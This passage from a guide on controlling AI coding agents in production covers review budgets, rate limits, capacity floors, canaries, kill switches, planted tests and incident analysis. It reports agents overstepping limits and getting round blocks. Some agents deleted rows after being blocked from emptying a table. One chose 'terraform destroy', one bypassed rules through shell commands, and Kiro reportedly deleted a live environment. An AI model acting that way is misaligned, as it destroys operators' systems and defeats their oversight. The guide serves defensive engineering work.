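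The pair could instead spend their two hours reviewing all 120 changes for a minute each. They would see all 51 dangerous changes, but less carefully. This would stop more of them only if a one-minute review was at least 42% as likely to reveal a fault as a ten-minute one. That might be true for a short change with an obvious mistake, but it seems unlikely for a migration that locks the orders table, or for the hundredth change of the day.

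The shop can't train a risk model like Meta's, because it may have had only a handful of incidents to learn from. It can start with rules based on which files a change touches. Meta once used such rules and found them imprecise, since they held back a change that only added a comment to a sensitive file. They also took constant work to maintain. A small company with one codebase can probably tolerate these problems.

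The rules shouldn't treat a change as safe just because it is short. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's video service, found that the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of risk, and that code complexity was a much better one. At the shop, a one-line edit could send every refund to the wrong account.

The shop might begin with these rules for code, while the engineer continues to read every Terraform plan:

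| Kind of change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Wording, page layout, comments and new tests | The existing tests and an automated reviewer |
| Other code | The same, plus a person if the automated reviewer finds any risk |
| Payments, refunds, logins and database migrations | The developer or the engineer, whichever of them didn't ask for the change |
| The pipeline, the approval rules and files that instruct agents | The developer or the engineer, whichever of them didn't ask for the change |

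If reviewers have to review more than about 12 changes a day, the team should slow the agents down or require approval for fewer kinds of changes. Otherwise, reviews will get shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

The shop will learn more about its rules by tracing each incident back to the change that caused it, and checking who approved that change, than by checking a random sample of the unread changes. If nobody had read the change, similar changes should go to a person from then on. If somebody had read and approved it, the shop needs a test for that fault, since another reader would probably miss it too. A random sample wouldn't show whether the rules work. With 29 dangerous changes among 27,000, a sample of five a day would include about one a year, and the reviewer might not recognise it.

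## Limiting how fast and how far a change can spread

Even if the shop's two people review the riskiest changes, some dangerous ones will reach production unread. The harm each one does depends largely on how much of the system it can affect before something stops it. Four older failures that didn't involve a language model show how quickly automation can spread a mistake.

### Commands that selected too many machines

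Google keeps racks of servers in other companies' buildings to relay and cache its content. When it retires a rack, an automated process overwrites every disk so that nobody can recover the data. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a run that erased one rack's disks but failed at a later step, so Google ran the process again to find the fault. The program retrieved a list of the rack's active machines, which was empty because the first run had already processed them. It then used that list as a filter, but the machine database treated an empty filter as no filter and selected every machine of this kind in the world.

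The process took thousands of servers offline within minutes. Google's *Emergency Response* says that on-call engineers got an alert about one small site, then about sites everywhere, and disabled all of the team's automation. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to larger sites, so users noticed little except slower responses. Accounts differ on whether reinstalling most of the machines took two days or three.

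No check had compared the number of machines to be erased with the single rack that Google meant to retire, and the rate limits were too loose to slow the erasure. Google spent several weeks adding checks and making the process safe to run twice. Three years later, a similar fault took some of these racks out of service, and Google says the earlier fixes dramatically reduced how many racks it affected and how fast it spread. Google gives no numbers, but this is the only one of the four cases with a report of how the new safeguards performed in a second failure.

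Amazon's S3 storage service failed in February 2017 after an engineer mistyped an input to a command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a billing system, but the command also removed servers from two other systems. One tracks where every stored file is, and the other finds space for new files. Both needed a full restart, which AWS hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 am, and S3 was working normally again at 1:54 pm.

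The engineer had permission to run the command, so permission checks alone couldn't have stopped it. The tool didn't enforce a minimum capacity. AWS changed it to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below the capacity it needs.

### A fault that nobody stopped for 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a faulty software update at a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 Knight was installing new software on its eight order-routing servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

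When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

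Several checkpoints were missing or had no effect:

- Knight didn't require a second technician to check the deployment.
- Its systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that average pace, it would have passed the limit in under a second.
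- Senior staff saw the positions growing, on a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC's settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its deployments, order routers, automatic trading limits and incident response. The order also criticises Knight's handling of earlier failures. After losing nearly $7.5 million in 2011 by trading on test data, Knight made changes to prevent that exact mistake but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

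### A stop that other automation reversed

In August 2016 Reddit's engineers switched off the dangerous program, their autoscaler, before moving their register of working servers to a new system. The autoscaler adds and removes servers as traffic changes, and it relied on that register. The engineers planned to connect each server to the new register, then connect the autoscaler and switch it back on.

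Reddit's engineers had moved about a third of the servers when Puppet, a tool that regularly resets machines to their intended configuration, detected that the autoscaler was off and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, so it treated every server that had moved as unhealthy and terminated it. This removed about a third of Reddit's servers, according to the engineer Neil Williams in a talk transcribed by InfoQ. O'Reilly's *Governor* says it was nearly all of them, but Williams worked at Reddit and his figure fits how far the move had progressed.

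Replacement servers started quickly, but the new cache servers, which keep copies of popular data so that the databases don't have to fetch it each time, were empty. The databases therefore received far more requests than they could handle. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and wasn't back to normal until three hours after the outage began.

*Reddit’s Architecture* (Williams, 2017) concluded that tools that take destructive actions need sanity checks and complex procedures need checklists reviewed by a colleague. Reddit's next autoscaler will not act on too many servers at once.

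### What changes when an agent runs the commands

A faulty script repeats the same mistake until someone stops it, so a fix can target that mistake, but an agent may try something else when blocked. Kaya and colleagues tested agents on databases that blocked them from emptying a table, and some deleted its rows instead. Grigorev's agent was deleting duplicates one by one when it decided that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner. A limit of ten on one delete command wouldn't have restrained the agents in either case.

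The limit should therefore apply to the resource, counting servers removed from service or rows deleted, regardless of which command is used or who runs it. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, make this argument about Google's ordinary automation. They compare the disk erasure with a later mistake, in which a script for retiring old network switches matched an entire set of load balancers (machines that share out incoming traffic) because the data it relied on had changed. The causes were unrelated, but both failures sent far too many machines to be retired. Google therefore built one central service to check such requests. A program submits the target and the intended action, and the service returns yes or no, with a reason. Perot and Schulman say the service has prevented many outages since 2009, but they don't give a number.

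A script would do nothing with that reason unless its author had planned for it, but an agent can read "only 360 servers left in service, ask the on-call engineer" and ask the engineer. Agents could also read messages that people ignore. An agent checking Knight's email that morning might well have connected 97 mentions of a supposedly retired program with the software installed that week, and it would have had about an hour and a half to act before the market opened.

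Google already uses AI this way. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a read-only system that spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, similar past incidents and possible causes before an alert reaches an engineer. In an experiment, a suggested cause alone shortened the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident were associated with a reduction of roughly 44% in that time for the incidents they supported. In both cases, people still chose the response.

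Agents also draw wrong conclusions from what they read, as the PocketOS agent did when it guessed that a deletion would affect only staging. Google had a similar failure with ordinary automation. It had set up a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine was empty, and wiped the whole cluster. Google had other copies of the data. An agent that notices warnings may prevent some failures, but the limits have to be set for the times it misses them.

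### Setting a rate limit and a floor

A rate limit caps how many actions can happen in a given period. Perot and Schulman's example allows at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers to be retired per hour. A concurrency limit caps how many actions can run at once, for example at most 5% of a data centre's cache machines rebooting together.

Slowing automation down gives people time to notice a mistake. A slower script at Atlassian, for example, would have deleted fewer sites before the first customer complained. But automation limited to retiring 1% of capacity an hour could still retire all of it in 100 hours, so it also needs a minimum capacity below which it can't retire any more.

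Suppose a company has 400 web servers and asks an agent to remove those it doesn't need. The agent can remove at most 2% of the fleet (eight servers) per step and must leave at least 90% (360 servers) in place.

| Step | Servers the agent asks to remove | Servers that would remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 392 | Allowed |
| 2 | 8 | 384 | Allowed |
| 3 | 8 | 376 | Allowed |
| 4 | 8 | 368 | Allowed |
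| 5 | 8 | 360 | Allowed |
| 6 | 8 | 352 | Refused |

If the system also requires ten minutes between steps, the fifth comes 40 minutes after the first, so an engineer who gets an alert at the first step has that long to intervene. If she misses the alert, the company loses 40 servers.

Several details decide whether these limits work:

- *The total has to stay fixed.* If the program recalculates 90% from whatever is running at the start of each job, the floor drops every time. Ten jobs that each removed a tenth would leave about 140 servers.
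- *Only working servers should count.* If 12 of the 400 are already broken, 388 are in service, and the floor stops the agent after three steps instead of five.
- *Each kind of server needs its own floor.* If 30 of the 400 are caches, the agent could remove all of them without reaching 360. Reddit's empty caches and the two systems hit by Amazon's command show why this matters.
- *All agents have to share one count.* Two agents might both see 368 servers, and each remove eight, leaving 352. The system has to check the count and reserve the removal in one operation. AWS had its DynamoDB failure because a check was out of date by the time a program acted on it.
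- *Missing data should stop the job.* Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends watching for empty or sharply smaller input, carrying on in the previous state and raising an alert. If a third of the servers vanish from a register within minutes, the register is probably wrong.

Percentage limits don't work for a very small fleet. Two per cent of the shop's six web servers is less than one server, so the shop should change one server at a time and keep at least five running. Fixed limits can also apply to refunds. If the shop rarely makes more than ten refunds an hour, it could hold an agent's further refunds once the agent has made twenty, or refunded $1,000, within an hour.

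Additions also need a limit. O'Reilly gives the example of a scheduler that keeps starting servers to clear a queue before a deadline, but misses the deadline and leaves the company with an enormous bill.

A limit is in effect an approval given in advance. In Google's *Automation with Pierre Palatin*, an interview with one of its engineers, Palatin agrees that limiting what automation may do resembles manual approval, since a person can rule out mistakes that are obvious to people but not to the program. The engineer at the 400-server company decides once that the company needs at least 360 servers. The agent then contacts her only when it reaches that minimum, and she might lower the minimum if traffic has fallen. If she has to lower it every week, she is setting it too high.

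### Rolling out gradually and halting automatically

New code can break every server without removing any of them, so it would trigger neither limit. The usual safeguard is to install the code first on a few servers, called canaries, and then on the rest in stages if the canaries stay healthy.

Google once instructed its engineers to look at the graphs before continuing. Palatin says that software now does this, and that engineers objected at first because it sometimes missed a spike that any person would have seen. He says it was still more accurate overall, because people missed things all the time, but he gives no figures. The software either statistically compares the canaries with their normal behaviour or checks them against a limit somebody has set, such as an error rate below 1%.

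The rollout should halt unless the check passes. If it continues unless the check fails, it will also continue when a broken monitoring system reports no failure. After Google's disk erasure began, for example, the automation also removed the monitoring for the sites it was shutting down.

A canary reveals only the faults that its traffic triggers. Knight installed its software in stages from 27 July, but the trading programme it was written for didn't start until 1 August, so the staged installation probably couldn't have exposed the problem. Google once tested a new feature thoroughly on canaries, then made a configuration change that it considered low-risk and tested less carefully. The change combined the feature with a rarely used keyword, and systems across Google began crashing and restarting almost simultaneously. The engineer who made the change happened to be reading a chat channel,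 saw the complaints and reversed it within five minutes.

Rare faults take longer to detect at small companies because they have less traffic. Suppose the shop takes 600 orders an hour across six servers, so a canary on one server handles about 100. If new code breaks one order in 200, the canary needs about 600 orders, or six hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). A fault that breaks one order in five would show up within minutes.

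Agents make this wait harder to sustain. If the shop's 120 changes a day arrived evenly around the clock and each spent six hours on a canary, 30 would be under test at any time, and any of them could be the cause of a failure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect such waiting periods to become a bottleneck at Google and want tests that adapt to the change, but they say the company still has to invest in them.

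They also point out that reversing a release gets riskier when changes arrive quickly, because going back to the last good version may remove a dozen later changes, including security fixes. They recommend feature flags, settings that turn off one piece of code while leaving the rest installed. The shop could put the gift message behind a flag, show it to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and have a program turn it off if failed payments rise. A flag can't undo a database migration, so the migration still needs its own check.

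### Making a stop stay stopped

A circuit breaker is a control that blocks further actions after something goes wrong, until someone resets it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require them for agents at Google, along with rate limits for each agent, to prevent runaway loops. Perot and Schulman's service has a version that stops it from approving more upgrades to network switches if recent upgrades have broken any switches.

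The breaker has to measure something that reveals the fault. Knight's router could have compared the orders it received with the orders it sent, but the SEC says Knight had no such control. A few hundred orders in and several thousand out would have justified disconnecting the router. For an agent, useful measures include the share of its recent actions that failed, the number of times it has retried the same task, and any rise in the errors customers encounter after it acts. The agent shouldn't be able to reset the breaker, because it may do so just to finish its task.

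People also need a way to stop everything themselves. Reddit's engineers stopped the autoscaler, but Puppet restarted it, as it was designed to. Williams suggested adding a line at the top of the autoscaler's script that makes it exit immediately, so that restarting it would have had no effect. Removing the autoscaler's permission to terminate servers would be stronger, because that would also cover a second copy running elsewhere. The shop can do the same by disabling the agent's login at the cloud provider. Closing the agent's window isn't enough if a timer can restart it or if it has already started other programs.

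Systems that restore logins automatically must not restore the agent's login. If Terraform manages the shop's logins, its next apply might re-enable the agent, so the engineer should also record the stop in the Terraform configuration.

A stop control also shouldn't depend on the system it has to stop. For the first two hours of the S3 failure, AWS couldn't update its status page because the update tool used S3. Google's engineers lost access to their corporate network during the faulty configuration change, and some went to secure rooms with a separate connection to production.

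Somebody also has to be willing to use it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. At the shop, either person should be able to stop all agents without asking the other. If the agents work in small steps, a false alarm only delays a few tasks. Stopping an agent halfway through a step can leave a mess, as when Grigorev cancelled his apply and had to clean up duplicates.

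### Google's controls on agents in production

Papapanagiotou and colleagues combine many of these safeguards in a design for agents that respond to incidents. It assigns each agent a level of autonomy:

| Level | Investigates the problem | Approves the response | Carries it out | Decides what to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
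| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3 | Software, in well-defined situations | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

An agent moves up a level only for particular kinds of incident, and only after it has done well on past incidents for which an expert has confirmed the correct response. It gets no credit for recommending "roll back" unless it names the right program and version. At L4, the agent is supposed to try another response if the first one fails. This is useful in an outage, but it means a limit on one command isn't enough.

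Google checks the risk of each proposed action and can lower the level based on the result. Because the agents have separate identities, Google can also reserve some actions for people.

The agents' requests for changes go to a control plane called Actus, which works like this:

1. It gives the agent a list of the tools it may use, such as one that moves traffic away from a site, and turns the agent's request into an exact plan.
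2. It performs the required dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions under way that might conflict.
3. If the agent has asked to act at L3 but the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.
4. It carries out the plan and keeps checking whether the action worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere. Google requires that its underlying tools be unable to take down production on their own, whether a person or an agent uses them.

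Checking for an open incident is an easy way to stop an overeager agent, which often acts on something that nobody reported. The check would be much less useful if the agent could open incidents itself. Lowering the level is also sensible, but it sends people approval requests when they are busiest. In a large outage, many agents might be affected at once, and a tired engineer would face a queue of approval requests. Refusing all but a few kinds of request would be safer than asking her about each one.

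The results so far don't show how well Actus works. One agent, AI Operator, has run on thousands of incidents, acting alone on minor ones and needing an engineer's approval for critical operations. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often its responses were right, or how many bad requests Actus stopped. The 10% and 44% improvements come from tools that help people diagnose problems, so they are evidence for L1, not L3. The design is still a good model, because most of its parts address failures that have already occurred in ordinary automation.

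A small team can copy the main idea without building Actus. The shop's agent could send requests to a short program that holds the only login able to restart or remove servers. The program would check that at least five of the six servers were healthy after the action, that ten minutes had passed since the previous one, and that neither person had switched agents off.

### When an emergency needs more speed

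Limits like these can delay urgent repairs. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the 400 web servers, and each server has to restart to install the fix. At eight servers every ten minutes, the job takes 50 steps, or more than eight hours.

Perot and Schulman's service allows overrides for this reason, and they give faster security patches as an example. An override can force an approval, turn off a limit or change its numbers. It can apply to named machines or one kind of action. It has a maximum duration and expires automatically. The engineer could allow 40 restarts at a time for the next two hours, without changing the minimum number of servers that must stay in service. The job would then take ten steps, or 100 minutes, and 360 servers would stay in service throughout.

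The agent can ask for an override, but a person should grant it. Otherwise an agent that has run into a limit could get past it by describing its task as urgent. Occasionally the company has to remove the floor itself, for example if attackers control half the servers and it needs to shut them all down, and it should use break-glass access to do that.

Knight's staff spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it, which shows the danger of removing every limit in a hurry. If they had removed the new software from one server and compared its incoming and outgoing orders before continuing, they would probably have seen that the repair was making things worse. They also needed to stop trading immediately, and no limit should have slowed that. Disconnecting a faulty system therefore needs different rules from repairing it.

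Some repairs have to happen faster than a person can make them. Engineers used to take 30 to 90 minutes to switch one of Google's advertising databases from a failed main copy to a spare. Google needed the switch to take less than 30 seconds, and it built a program that met that target 95% of the time. Limiting how many databases such a program can switch at once needn't slow it in ordinary use, because each switch affects only one database. If it tries to switch fifty at once, the fault may be in the program or its monitoring, and an engineer should check before it continues.

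## Testing the checkpoints and diagnosing an incident

A developer using Google's Gemini CLI wanted to prevent the agent from ever deleting a branch of code. The tool had loaded 14 rules against dangerous commands and listed them as active, but it wasn't applying them to shell commands, so the agent was still able to delete a branch twice. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs this and 29 other episodes from public reports about three coding agents. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes people noticed only after the damage. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these counts aren't failure rates.

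In another episode, a "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's own checks for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. A settings page is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint works. The shop can test a permission by trying the forbidden action, and should repeat the test after every upgrade or mode change. Testing a reviewer takes more work, because a person or a model may catch one dangerous request and miss the next.

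### Planting dangerous-looking requests

A planted test is a request that looks dangerous, can't do any harm, and reaches the reviewer by the usual route. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did this by changing only the text of one permission prompt. The shop can do the same with a Terraform plan:

1. The developer copies a real plan from last month and adds the deletion of something the shop still uses, such as the store of customers' photos.
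2. The pipeline shows the engineer this text in the usual place. The fingerprint matches no plan file, so if she approves it, the pipeline has nothing to apply.
3. The pipeline records her answer and tells her at once that it was a test. Otherwise she might spend the afternoon looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

She should know that the team runs such tests, but not when. The shop can test the automated reviewer by submitting a batch of proposed commands without running any of them. The batch should include some harmless commands, to measure how often the reviewer blocks commands needlessly.

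Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, and at many airports screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport found 88% of the planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes will score better than they would against real weapons. The engineer's score would be inflated in the same way if a planted plan deleted a server the shop had never owned.

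Planting test cases also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searching for rare letters found 68% of them in ordinary trials and 75.6% when the researchers planted extra ones. But planting one kind of target doesn't help people find another, so an engineer who has seen ten planted database deletions may catch the eleventh and still miss a firewall rule that opens the database to the internet. The developer should vary the cases and score each kind separately.

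### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the engineer has approved 60 ordinary plans in a row. If one plan in 100 deserves rejection, a reviewer who catches every bad plan still has a 55% chance of approving all 60 (0.99⁶⁰), because that is the chance that none of them is bad. A reviewer who reads nothing always approves all 60, so the engineer's record is only weak evidence that she reads the plans. A record of 60 approved permission prompts would be even weaker evidence. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command still approves all 60 almost 99% of the time.

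Every planted case should be rejected, so the team learns far more from the same number of cases. If the engineer misses a proportion *p* of such cases, and each case is independent, the chance that she misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score on 60 cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. After a perfect score, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that her miss rate on cases like these is below about 5%. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on a rate at about 3/*n* when something never happens in *n* cases.

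| Planted cases | Misses | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The team can choose its own confidence level, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends over using the fixed rule of three. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score on 60 cases rises to 7.4%.

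Medical researchers apply the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first checking how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm. For the shop, the equivalent question is whether the planted cases resembled the real danger, since sixty copies of one obvious deletion are closer to one test than to sixty.

Sixty cases are also too many for the engineer. She reads one or two plans a day, so 60 a year would mean one fake for every four to eight real plans, and she would be far more alert than usual. One a month is more practical. At that pace she would need five years without a miss to show that her miss rate is below 5%, but the tests would soon expose a checkpoint that has stopped working. If she misses half of all bad plans, she has a 3% chance of catching all of the first five. Frequent testing doesn't change how the automated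 reviewer performs, so the shop can give it 300 varied cases at once. It should repeat some of them, since Claude Code's reviewer has given different answers on the same actions.

### Using the ordinary logs

The shop can collect several other measures without planting anything. They are cheaper, and each is easy to misread.

If the engineer used to reject one plan in ten and now rejects none, somebody should find out why. She may have stopped reading, but the agent may also have improved, or the pipeline may be catching bad plans before she sees them. A high rate is ambiguous too. Anthropic reports that since mid-May the automated reviewer has blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". The figure shows that the reviewer blocks things, but someone would have to check a sample to know how many blocks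 were right. The engineer can make her own rate more useful by recording a reason for each rejection, such as "wrong server" or "don't like the name".

Comparing approval time with plan length can identify approvals that nobody read, but it can't confirm that somebody read the others. If the engineer approves a 400-line plan eight seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it. If long plans take her no longer than short ones over several months, she is probably reading only the count at the bottom. The clock should start when she opens the plan, so that a lunch break before then doesn't count as reading time. Even then, a long approval may include a phone call, or she may leave the window open if she knows that the team checks the times. A quick approval may follow a conversation in which the developer went through every line with her.

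A rising count of break-glass access suggests that the pipeline is broken or that people have got tired of it. A count of zero may mean that nobody needed emergency access, or that people have found another way in. To check, the shop can match each production change in the cloud provider's log to a pipeline run or an emergency record. A change that matches neither was made through a route missing from the inventory. This comparison is probably the best log measure for a small team, because it doesn't depend on judging how attentive anyone was.

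*Change fail rates for agents and people.* The shop should record them separately, but an overall comparison can point the wrong way if agents get the easier work. Suppose a year's changes went like this:

| Author | Wording changes that failed | Migrations that failed | All changes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
| People | 1 of 100 (1%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

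Agents have the lower failure rate overall, but their migrations failed twice as often as people's. Even that difference could be chance with so few failures. The shop also needs a rule for changes that an agent drafted and the developer half rewrote. It should watch the number of failures as well as the rate, because agents in this example caused three times as many failures despite their lower rate.

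### Five questions after an incident

When something goes wrong, the team should first disable the agent's login and copy the logs. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough. In one of Yan's episodes, the agent stopped editing when a user typed "STOP", but then ran a command to reverse its edits without checking for unsaved work.

The team can then ask five questions in order:

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no |
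|---|---|---|
| Was there a checkpoint? | The inventory and the written procedure | Add one, or add a limit or a delay |
| Did anything enforce it? | What the login could do at the time | Replace the instruction with a permission or a second party |
| Did the action reach it? | Pipeline logs and the agent's mode | Close the route that went around it |
| Did anyone read the proposal? | Approval times, comments and the exact text on the screen | Send fewer requests, show them more clearly, or have a program check them |
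| Would a person doing the task by hand have stopped? | A trial with someone who doesn't know the outcome | Fix the weakness for people as well as agents |

The team should start with the first "no" but go through the whole list, because several things may have failed. The Gemini CLI rules fail the second question. In another of Yan's episodes, a Claude Code user had kept safety rules in a subfolder, and the software loaded them only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. The agent used shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file spread to the backups. That incident fails the third question, and writing the rules more forcefully wouldn't have helped. The DataTalks.Club incident fails the fourth, because the owner agreed to a destroy command without reading a list of what it would destroy.

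The fifth question is the hardest, because anyone who knows that a database disappeared will say they would have stopped. A fairer test is to give the same task and information to a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident, and have them work on a copy of the system. If they stop, the team should find out why. Perhaps they knew something the agent didn't, or had time to look at a name. If they carry on, as Atlassian's engineers did when they deleted 883 sites, a new rule for agents alone won't fix the weakness.

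Yan reduced hindsight bias differently, by writing down each action's possible outcomes before its actual one. Incident reviews should do the same. The Gemini CLI user recovered the branch from another copy, so the incident did little damage, but any work that existed only in that branch would have been lost. A team that looks only at the actual damage might not repair the rules.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

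In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times and Amazon explain the outage differently.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees also described a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

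Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

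The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon calls the event brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, and it describes Kiro's default behavior without saying whether Kiro asked this engineer for permission. Amazon also said the second event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", but its statement to The Decoder refers to "these events". Something may have happened that Amazon doesn't count as affecting AWS, though the plural could also be careless drafting.

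Other coverage doesn't settle the dispute. The Reuters story in The Standard, for example, repeats the same Financial Times report and adds Amazon's reply. Amazon has better access to the facts than anyone else, but it also has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells Kiro.

The five questions show where the gaps are:

| Question | Financial Times account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
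| Was there a checkpoint? | Yes: AWS would normally require a second person's approval | Yes: the role should have been narrower, and Kiro asks by default |
| Did anything enforce it? | No: the engineers could proceed without approval | No: the role allowed too much |
| Did the action reach it? | No | Not the limit on the role; Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro asked |
| Did anyone read the proposal? | Apparently not: a senior employee says the agent worked "without intervention" | Amazon doesn't say |
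| Would a person have stopped? | Probably, if the task was a small repair | Amazon says the same issue could have arisen by hand |

Amazon's answer to the last question is about what the role permitted. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Someone repairing a live service by hand would probably hesitate before deleting all of it. Rebuilding from scratch is sometimes the right repair, though, and nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineers had asked for.

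If the Financial Times is right, AWS should give agents their own, narrower identity and require a second person to approve any deletion they propose. If Amazon is right, a rule for agents alone would miss the problem, and AWS should look for other roles that grant more access than intended. After the interruption, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This fits both accounts, because in both, one engineer's access was enough to interrupt a live service, whether the engineer or the agent chose the command. The Decoder argues that adding this safeguard only afterwards casts doubt on the claim of user error, but this is a weak argument because companies add safeguards after human mistakes too.

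How much the rule helps depends on what the colleague reviews. If she approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, she may notice that the role is too broad, but an agent can still delete the environment without her seeing the command. If she approves each exact change, she has a chance to catch both the broad role and the deletion, provided she reads the change. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The shop needs approval of each exact change, which its pipeline already provides for Terraform plans.

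Reviewing every change an agent makes needn't slow it much if it mostly investigates. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that one of Kiro's teams uses to diagnose alarms. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team says it can put the rest behind a gate.

### The missing denominator in incident collections

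Incident collections can lose the details of a dispute like this one. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" to production, which neither side claims. The Financial Times reported that engineers allowed Kiro to make the changes, and Amazon blames the engineer's role. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page is more careful, qualifying the deletion with "reportedly" and including Amazon's denial.

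Even an accurate collection of incident reports couldn't give a failure rate, because uneventful runs go unreported and nobody publishes how many agent actions lie behind the reports. A hundred deletions could mean a rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, depending on whether agents took 100,000 risky actions or 100 million. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* gathered 547 safety failures from public reports and found that the most consequential arose in ordinary tasks, not from deliberate misuse. This helps in choosing what to test, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are riskier, because they are also most of what agents do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) starts from 20,574 real sessions instead of from complaints, so it can give a failure rate per session, although a session can contain hundreds of actions.

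Comparisons within a collection of records can also mislead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records, including researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws as well as real accidents. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those where a person had to approve consequential actions and 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This difference alone does not show that approval prevents harm.

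The difference comes largely from how the records reached the public:

| Records | Approval required | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and accidents in real use | 2, both with harm | 33, of which 30 with harm |
| Reported flaws and researchers' demonstrations | 23, none with harm | 26, of which 2 with harm |

Nearly all the approval records describe flaws or demonstrations, which seldom hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for their whole catalogue as if each group had the same mix of records, the gap shrank to 41% against 45%. They warn against attributing even this smaller gap to autonomy. The totals also depend on who publishes, since leaving out one website's records raises the overall share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

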